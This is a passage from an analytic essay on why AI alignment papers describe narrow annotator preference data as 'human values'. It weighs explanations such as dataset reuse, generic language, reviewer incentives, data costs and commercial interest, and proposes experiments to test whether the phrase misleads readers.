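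There is some direct evidence that reusing datasets leads to wrong descriptions. For example, Afzali and colleagues put results from GPT-4's labels in a column headed "Human". But if reuse were the main cause of broad claims, people who build a dataset should describe it more carefully than people who borrow it, and the evidence for this is mixed. The TL;DR, InstructGPT and PRISM papers mostly keep their claims narrow, but the HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback papers apply "human values" to their own results. Reuse may explain how a loose description spreads, but it can't explain those two cases.

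### Broad headlines, narrow limitations

Psychologists have measured how often researchers use generics in the most visible parts of a paper. Generics are statements about a whole category that don't specify how many of its members they cover. The developmental psychologist Maureen Callanan contrasts "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with the generic "What 5-year-olds do" (UC Santa Cruz, 2019).

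In *Generic language in scientific communication* (2019), Jasmine DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues examined 1,149 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016. Their summary, reproduced in the blog post *Recently in the sister blog* (2020), reports that 89% of the articles described results with generics, while 73% didn't mention the participants' race. A plain-language account of the study in TheScienceBreaker adds that generics were more common in shorter formats. (It gives 79% instead of 89%.)

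The 89% figure makes the habit look more pervasive than it is, because an article counted if it had just one generic sentence. On average, only 16% of the classifiable sentences in abstracts were generic. If each sentence independently had a 16% chance of being generic, about 83% of ten-sentence sets would contain at least one generic sentence (1 − 0.84¹⁰).

DeJesus and colleagues also showed findings to 1,578 online workers and undergraduates, who judged the generic versions more important. This suggests that authors who want attention have a reason to write generically, even if they don't intend to exaggerate.

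A closer parallel comes from explainable AI, which tries to give people understandable reasons for a system's output. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 studies that tested such explanations on people. Nearly half didn't report which country or region the participants came from. In the other 107, Peters and Carman looked for "unrestricted" conclusions, which apply a result to users, people or humans in general. One of their examples is "humans often fail to trust an AI when they should".

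| Participants | Studies | With an unrestricted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Only from Western-type countries | 87 | 63 (72%) |
| From both kinds of country | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| Only from other countries | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Total | 107 | 75 (70%) |

If authors matched their claims to their evidence, studies with mixed samples should make unrestricted claims more often than other studies. Peters and Carman found no sign of this, but their test could easily have missed a modest difference because only 20 studies had any participants from outside Western-type countries. A single broad sentence was also enough for a whole paper to count as making unrestricted claims. Peters and Carman accept that some of the generalizations may be justified, since people everywhere may react alike to some kinds of explanation.

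Only one of 34 literature reviews of this research warned against overgeneralizing, and Peters and Carman found that this review overgeneralized too.

Neither study covered preference learning, so both support this explanation only by analogy. InstructGPT is a direct example, since its disclaimer appears in the introduction and not in the abstract, but one paper isn't enough to establish how common the pattern is.

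### What reviewers asked for

Perhaps reviewers prefer papers that claim more. All four NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) are public, which allows a small check. None of the reviewers asked who the annotators were or whom they represented. The closest questions were one about the number of judgments and one about the diversity of the training pairs. The reviewers cared more about novelty, comparisons with other systems and how well the paper was organised.

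Reviewers disagreed about the value of the paper's careful work with annotators. One praised the thought put into training them and found it useful to see their agreement rates beside the researchers'. Another wrote that maintaining a "high-touch relationship with labelers" "cannot be a good contribution". Yet the paper based its carefully limited claim on this supervision.

The reviews don't show that reviewers reward generality. One reviewer doubted that the paper would attract a "broad enough audience", but this doubt was about whether it suited NeurIPS or a language technology conference. The reviewer still raised the score from 6 to 7. The reviewer who dismissed the work with labelers also called the title vague and asked for a more specific one. The main claim was about the researchers' own standard, so reviewers had little reason to ask whom the annotators represented. Reviews of papers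 that claim alignment with "human values" would be a better test.

The reviews offer some support for two ideas that Lipton and Steinhardt label as speculation. The first is that strong results lead people to excuse weak arguments. The harshest TL;DR reviewer raised their score from 2 to 6 after the researchers replied, admitting they had underestimated the work and citing its "impressive results". However, the reviewer had changed their mind about the paper's quality, which had nothing to do with a broad claim. The second idea is that the field has grown faster than its supply of experienced reviewers, so misused terms get through. The reviewers' silence about annotators is consistent with this but is weak evidence for it.

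Authors write with reviewers in mind. Lipton recalls that early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations because even obscure ones tend to persuade reviewers of technical depth. A reference to human values might similarly make a narrow experiment seem important, but nobody has shown that it improves a paper's chances of acceptance.

### Expensive data and private contracts

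Lambert estimates that collecting preference data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. A smaller contract, at around $500,000, might deliver weekly batches for six weeks, and buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Data companies also favour large or famous customers, so newcomers may struggle to get data quickly. Some papers in Smart and colleagues' sample describe human labels as too expensive or slow to collect, and use models instead.

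These costs are a good reason to reuse an existing dataset, and the contracts that forbid publication leave outsiders with few recent ones to choose from. An author who can't find out who judged the data may just write "human preferences". But secrecy can't explain loose descriptions of TL;DR and HH-RLHF, which are both well documented. Cost could plausibly affect wording, probably mainly by encouraging reuse, but this is conjecture.

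### Selling an aligned product

Companies benefit when customers believe that a product shares their values, and Anthropic has used Constitutional AI as a selling point. Smart and colleagues quote the critic Dai (2025), who says alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise". Lipton and Steinhardt describe a less direct incentive. In Lipton's experience, press coverage of a startup's research sometimes attracts investors, and the press likes descriptions that make programs sound human. Lipton and Steinhardt admit that it may be hard to tell whether loose language attracted the investors or the investors encouraged the language.

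InstructGPT fits the commercial explanation poorly, because OpenAI already had customers using these models when it published its disclaimers in the paper and the announcement. Psychologists and explainable-AI researchers also generalize freely, though they have much less to sell. Commercial interest may influence product pages more than research papers. Someone could check this by comparing the product page and the paper for the same model.

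### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | Evidence that it broadens claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited vocabulary | Documented in a few papers | Papers that define "values" make broad claims as often as papers that don't |
| Shared benchmarks | Documented for individual errors | Teams that collect their own data describe it as loosely as teams that reuse data |
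| Pressure on titles and abstracts | By analogy with psychology and explainable AI | Abstracts of alignment papers are no broader than their discussion sections |
| Reviewing | Conjectural | Reviewers give the same scores to broad and narrow versions of one paper |
| Cost and secrecy | Conjectural | Papers using free, well-documented data make broad claims as often as others |
| Commercial interest | Conjectural | University papers make broad claims as often as company papers with similar data |

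Several of these explanations could be true at once. Researchers could test most of them by coding a few hundred papers, much as Peters and Carman did, but the question about reviewers needs an experiment.

The parallels from other fields suggest that much of the cause has nothing to do with alignment. In 1976, after harshly criticising his colleagues, McDermott expressed his faith that people in other fields would turn out to have "equally bad faults".

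### Whether readers take the phrase as shorthand

The persistence of the broad claims may need less explanation than critics think, because specialists may read "aligned with human values" as "trained on preference data" and not be misled. Mitchell considers this defence for words such as "read" and "think", which scientists use about programs while knowing that programs don't read or think as people do. She replies that the shorthand can still mislead the public and journalists, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems.

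Zhang, Wang and colleagues' appeal to annotators' subjectivity, in a study of labels they knew came from GPT-4, fits her point about experts.

Peters and colleagues tested a version of the defence in their 2026 experiment on scientific conclusions, which compared 192 laypeople with 240 experts, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. If experts mentally add the missing qualifications to a plain present-tense statement, spelling them out should make little difference to experts, and less than it makes to laypeople.

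Psychologists and biomedical researchers did not treat a plain statement and its past-tense version as equivalent. Changing the statement to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely it applied by 0.49 points more than it lowered laypeople's, on a five-point scale. For biomedical researchers, the extra drop was 0.24 points.

The defence is partly right, because both groups of experts took plain statements to apply less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points. Experts from other fields did not differ reliably from laypeople, which suggests that this narrower reading depends on knowing the subject. A phrase that misleads few alignment researchers could therefore still mislead a doctor or a lawyer.

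ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 interpreted the plain statements most broadly, rating how widely they apply 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than laypeople did. When asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic version 52% of the time, compared with 6% for the human participants. Peters and colleagues also cite earlier research in which language models often replaced qualified claims with generic ones when summarizing scientific texts. An AI-written summary could therefore turn "the stated preferences of a specific group of people" into "human preferences". The experiment didn't test this, and newer models may do it less often.

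Psychology and medicine may also be poor guides to alignment research, but the design would transfer easily. Researchers could take abstracts from real papers and prepare three versions of each. The first would keep the phrase "aligned with human values", the second would delete it, and the third would replace it with a description of the judges, the task and the instructions. Without the second version, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of the added detail.

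Alignment researchers, other computer scientists and officials who buy AI systems would each read one version, either with the phrase or without it. They would then say who they thought had judged the data, whether people in another country would probably agree with those judgments, and whether they would trust the model with a different task. If the phrase is only shorthand, alignment researchers should give much the same answers for both versions. If officials who see the phrase expect wider agreement or trust the model further than those who don't, then it misleads some of the people who rely on such claims, however specialists understand it.
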